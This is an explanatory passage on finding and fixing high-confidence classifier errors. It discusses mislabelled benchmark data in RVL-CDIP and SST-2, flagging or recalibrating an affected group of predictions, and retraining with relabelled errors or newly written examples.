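Real datasets often have more than 3% of their labels wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a review of all 400,000 documents in the standard collection for sorting scanned pages into 16 types, such as letters and invoices. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The collection's creators never published definitions of the types, so Larson and Leach had to write their own.

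The best reported model disagrees with these labels on 1.2% of the test documents. If the test labels are wrong as often as the rest, the model must repeat the collection's wrong label on at least 9.3% of them. An oracle with the same mistakes as the training data would therefore miss far more of the model's errors than it found.

Some apparent high-confidence errors are mistakes in the official labels. Berrada and colleagues found many of these after their method did badly on one pairing of models on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They read the 45 examples where the tested model gave the official label a probability below about 0.7%, and judged 75% of those labels wrong. Among the 136 examples below about 5%, they judged 67% wrong. Removing all 136 fixed the method's poor performance on that pairing. Such examples look like the most valuable finds in a search for confident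 errors, so a user should have someone recheck their labels before reporting them.

### What can the user do with the errors?

A user of a black-box classifier can stop relying on it for a group they can describe. Suppose the pool of 1,000 contains 100 white animals, including the 40 dogs. Sending every white animal classified as "cat" to a person takes 100 checks and catches 40 of the 50 errors. Only ten of the other 900 predictions are wrong, or 1.1%. The rule has to work without the true label, so it can select white animals but not white dogs specifically.

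Another option is to lower the confidence scores for that group. A single correction for all predictions would not do this, since the classifier may already be calibrated on average. The user needs to estimate the group's error rate from a random sample, because the examples found by the search would overstate it. If 12 of 30 randomly chosen white animals are dogs, the group's score should be about 0.6. With so few labels, though, the true error rate could be anywhere from 23% to 59%.

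If the user can't change how others use the scores, they can at least publish a warning that describes the group, its error rate and the number of labels used to estimate that rate. A warning is also useful when there is too little evidence to justify a correction. For example, three confirmed errors of the same kind aren't enough to establish an error rate, but a clinic that uses the classifier would still want to know about them.

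### Does retraining repair a blind spot?

Someone with access to the model can retrain it, most obviously by adding the errors with their correct labels to the training data. Lippmann and colleagues compared this with their own method, in which people or GPT-3.5 Turbo write new examples based on descriptions of the errors. Each method enlarged the training data by 2%.

Adding the relabelled errors cut high-confidence errors by about 8% on average across the 12 tests, while adding the new examples cut them by 22–23%. In the best case, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, examples from people reduced BERT's high-confidence errors from 952 to 418, while relabelled errors reduced them only to 911.

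However, relabelling was more dependable. It reduced the count in all 12 tests, and it did better than the participants' examples (10% against 3%) on the task that several of them misunderstood. It also takes almost no extra work once the user has the labels.

Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within about one percentage point of the original. Lippmann and colleagues counted high-confidence errors on altered text but did not report accuracy there, so the results don't show how many predictions became correct. Some predictions may still be wrong, but with confidence below the 0.65 threshold. That would still be useful if someone reviews low-confidence predictions.

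The test texts came from the same three datasets, and the same two programs altered them. The study therefore shows that the repairs carry over to new examples of the same kind, but it did not test texts from another source or other kinds of alteration. Other sources are worth testing because Larson and Leach found that image-only models trained on the scanned-document collection lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy on documents from elsewhere.

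To test a repair, the user needs new inputs from the affected group, preferably from another source, and a random sample of everything else in case the retraining caused new errors. The labels from the earlier random check remain useful if the user kept them out of the training data. But the bound computed from them does not apply to the new classifier, because its pool may include photos that the old one classified as dogs or labelled with low confidence.
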